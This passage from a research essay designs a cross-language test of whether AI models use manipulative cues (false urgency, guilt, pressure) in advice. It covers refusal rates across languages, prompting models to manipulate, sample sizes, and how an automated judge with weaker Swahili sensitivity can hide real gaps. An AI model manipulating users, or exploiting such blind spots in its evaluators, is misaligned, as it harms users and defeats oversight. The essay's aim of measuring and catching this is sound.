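Wording that would be pressure in one language may be polite in another. *We Politely Insist* (2025) tests how well models handle *taarof*, a Persian system of courtesy. Under *taarof*, a shopkeeper may insist that a customer need not pay, and a host may offer food several times because a guest's first refusal could be just politeness. An automated judge using English definitions of manipulation might label the shopkeeper's offer a false promise and the host's repeated offers pressure.

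Courtesy can also hide real pressure. If a chatbot offers a Persian speaker a subscription for the third time, it might be following custom or wearing the person down, and Persian speakers may well disagree about which. A false deadline is false in any language, so comparisons between languages should be more reliable for false urgency and false promises than for guilt or pressure to conform.

Models also give different advice in different languages when manipulation isn't involved. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, asked eight models 600 everyday questions about family, friends, relationships and work in 13 languages. They compared the advice written in each language with English advice from a model told to answer as a native speaker of that language. The English advice used more friendly and sociable words but focused less on the other person's feelings,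 and it was more likely to recommend confrontation.

Researchers therefore can't test a model's Korean advice by asking it to play a Korean speaker in English. But Won and Hu translated the real Korean replies into English before analysing them, and they warn that their results aren't evidence about actual communities. A Korean speaker would have to judge whether a Korean reply applies pressure.

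### A test that separates the accounts

A useful test would put the same harmless questions to the same models in several languages and also measure how often those models refuse harmful requests. Won and Hu's questions show that this is practical, although their languages are all fairly well resourced. Swahili and Yoruba speakers should write some of the questions, and translators should put those into English, so that the questions don't all start as English speakers' problems. The questions should also cover several kinds of advice, since Zaman and colleagues found that results from one task rarely carry over to another.

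Comparing certain languages could show whether manipulation is better predicted by refusal failures or by the amount of text in a language. In the HarmBench results, Llama gave unsafe answers about as often in Japanese as in Yoruba, although Japanese has far more text. Llama's advice should therefore be unusually manipulative in both languages if refusal failures predict manipulation, but only in Yoruba if the amount of text does. Grok allows a similar check because its refusals fail more often in English than in Bengali. If its advice were more manipulative in Bengali, the simple prediction that more refusal failures mean more manipulation would be wrong for that model.

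Each model would need to hold conversations under three sets of instructions, similar to those in the DeepMind experiments: to help the user, to pursue a commercial goal, or to pursue that goal with manipulative cues. If the threshold account is right, Swahili conversations should differ from English ones mainly when the model is told in Swahili to use manipulative cues. Some conversations should mix the two languages, and others should combine English instructions with a Swahili-speaking user.

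Researchers should measure refusal with closely matched harmful and harmless requests. This would distinguish a model that is worse at recognising harm from one that is less likely to refuse requests in general. They should also ask the model to restate what the user wants, so that they can separately analyse conversations it misunderstood.

Existing manipulation benchmarks automate most of the testing. *CogManip* (2026) tests 13 models in long conversations in which GPT-4o both plays the user and judges the result. In Swahili, a simulated user might write unnaturally or miss pressure it should react to. Swahili speakers could instead play the user themselves or write the user's messages in advance. Prewritten messages would be the same for every model but would make the conversations less natural.

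Native speakers should also grade the replies, in the original language and without seeing an automated verdict. If the same bilingual people grade both the English and the Swahili conversations, a strict grader will raise both rates instead of creating a false gap between the languages. Several people should grade each conversation, because graders may disagree. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted creative writing, raters saw sycophancy almost everywhere but agreed poorly about when it became excessive. They agreed much better about "tone policing", which shows clearly in the wording, for example as a forced shift to a neutral tone.

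Open models allow a stronger test. Researchers could recalibrate a model's refusals in Swahili, as Aziz and colleagues did, and measure its advice again. If the threshold account is right, the model should refuse more instructions to manipulate, but its ordinary advice should stay the same. Researchers could also train one copy of the model on examples of good advice in English and another copy on the same number of examples in Swahili. The output-property account would gain support if the English examples reduced cues in Swahili almost as much as the Swahili examples did, and the coverage account would gain support if the English examples barely reduced them.

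### How many conversations the test needs

Suppose a model uses a manipulative cue in 10% of English conversations and 15% of Swahili ones. A small test could easily miss this difference. Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. They also accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none. The number of conversations needed in each language is then

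n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. With rates of 0.10 and 0.15, p̄ is 0.125 and the calculation is

n = (0.9167 + 0.3925)² / 0.05² = 685.6

which rounds up to 686 conversations per language. The number depends heavily on the rates.

| True rates | Conversations per language |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
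| 10% and 15% | 686 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,841 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,141 |

The 10% starting rate is only an assumption. Akbulut and colleagues found cues in 8.8% of replies when the model had a covert goal, but they counted replies rather than conversations. With five replies per conversation, the share of conversations containing a cue could be anywhere from 8.8%, if the cues were bunched together, to 44%, if they were spread out. The rate is probably much lower for ordinary advice.

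The formula also assumes that conversations are independent. Repeating ten questions 69 times each would produce 690 conversations but much less information than 690 different questions. Testing whether refusal predicts restraint also requires many languages. With twelve languages, the correlation between refusal rates and cue rates would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. Twelve languages at 686 conversations each come to 8,232 conversations for one model under one set of instructions.

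### How a judge could hide the difference

An automated judge could grade 8,232 conversations cheaply, but it might erase the difference that researchers were looking for. Suppose it never flags a clean conversation by mistake, but catches 95% of the manipulative ones in English and only 65% in Swahili. It would then report

English: 0.95 × 10% = 9.5%

Swahili: 0.65 × 15% = 9.75%

The two languages would appear to have the same rate, although the true rate is 1.5 times as high in Swahili. A larger sample would not help, because the error comes from the judge. If the judge also wrongly flagged 5% of clean conversations in both languages, it would report exactly 14.0% for each.

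A catch rate of 65% is not especially pessimistic, since in the joint exercise the judge caught about half or fewer of each model's unacceptable Japanese replies. One of the papers reviewed in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* found very low agreement between a judge and people in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. Choosing the judge whose verdicts vary least between languages doesn't solve the problem, because Fu and Liu found that this judge was not always the most accurate.

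Researchers can correct the reported rate if they know the judge's sensitivity (the share of manipulative conversations it catches) and its specificity (the share of clean ones it passes). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, which comes from epidemiology:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a reported rate of 14.0% and a specificity of 95%, this gives

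English: (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 10%

Swahili: (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.65 + 0.95 − 1) = 15%

The correction recovers the true rates only if researchers use the right sensitivity for each language. If they used the English value for Swahili, they would get 10% for both languages and the gap would disappear again. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) raises a similar issue for models, distinguishing one calibration shared by all the models under test from a separate one for each. A test across languages may need a separate calibration for every combination of model and language.

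The correction also increases random error, because it divides by a number smaller than one. Even if researchers knew the judge's error rates exactly, they would need about 1,500 conversations per language in this example instead of 686.

Researchers would have to estimate those error rates from conversations that people had already graded. To find 100 manipulative conversations in Swahili at a rate of 15%, native speakers would have to grade about 670, almost as many as the whole test requires without a judge. Researchers could instead calibrate the judge on conversations where they told the model to manipulate, since cues are more common there. But those cues may also be more blatant, which would make the judge look better than it is on ordinary advice. For a first test of this size, it makes more sense for native speakers to grade everything.
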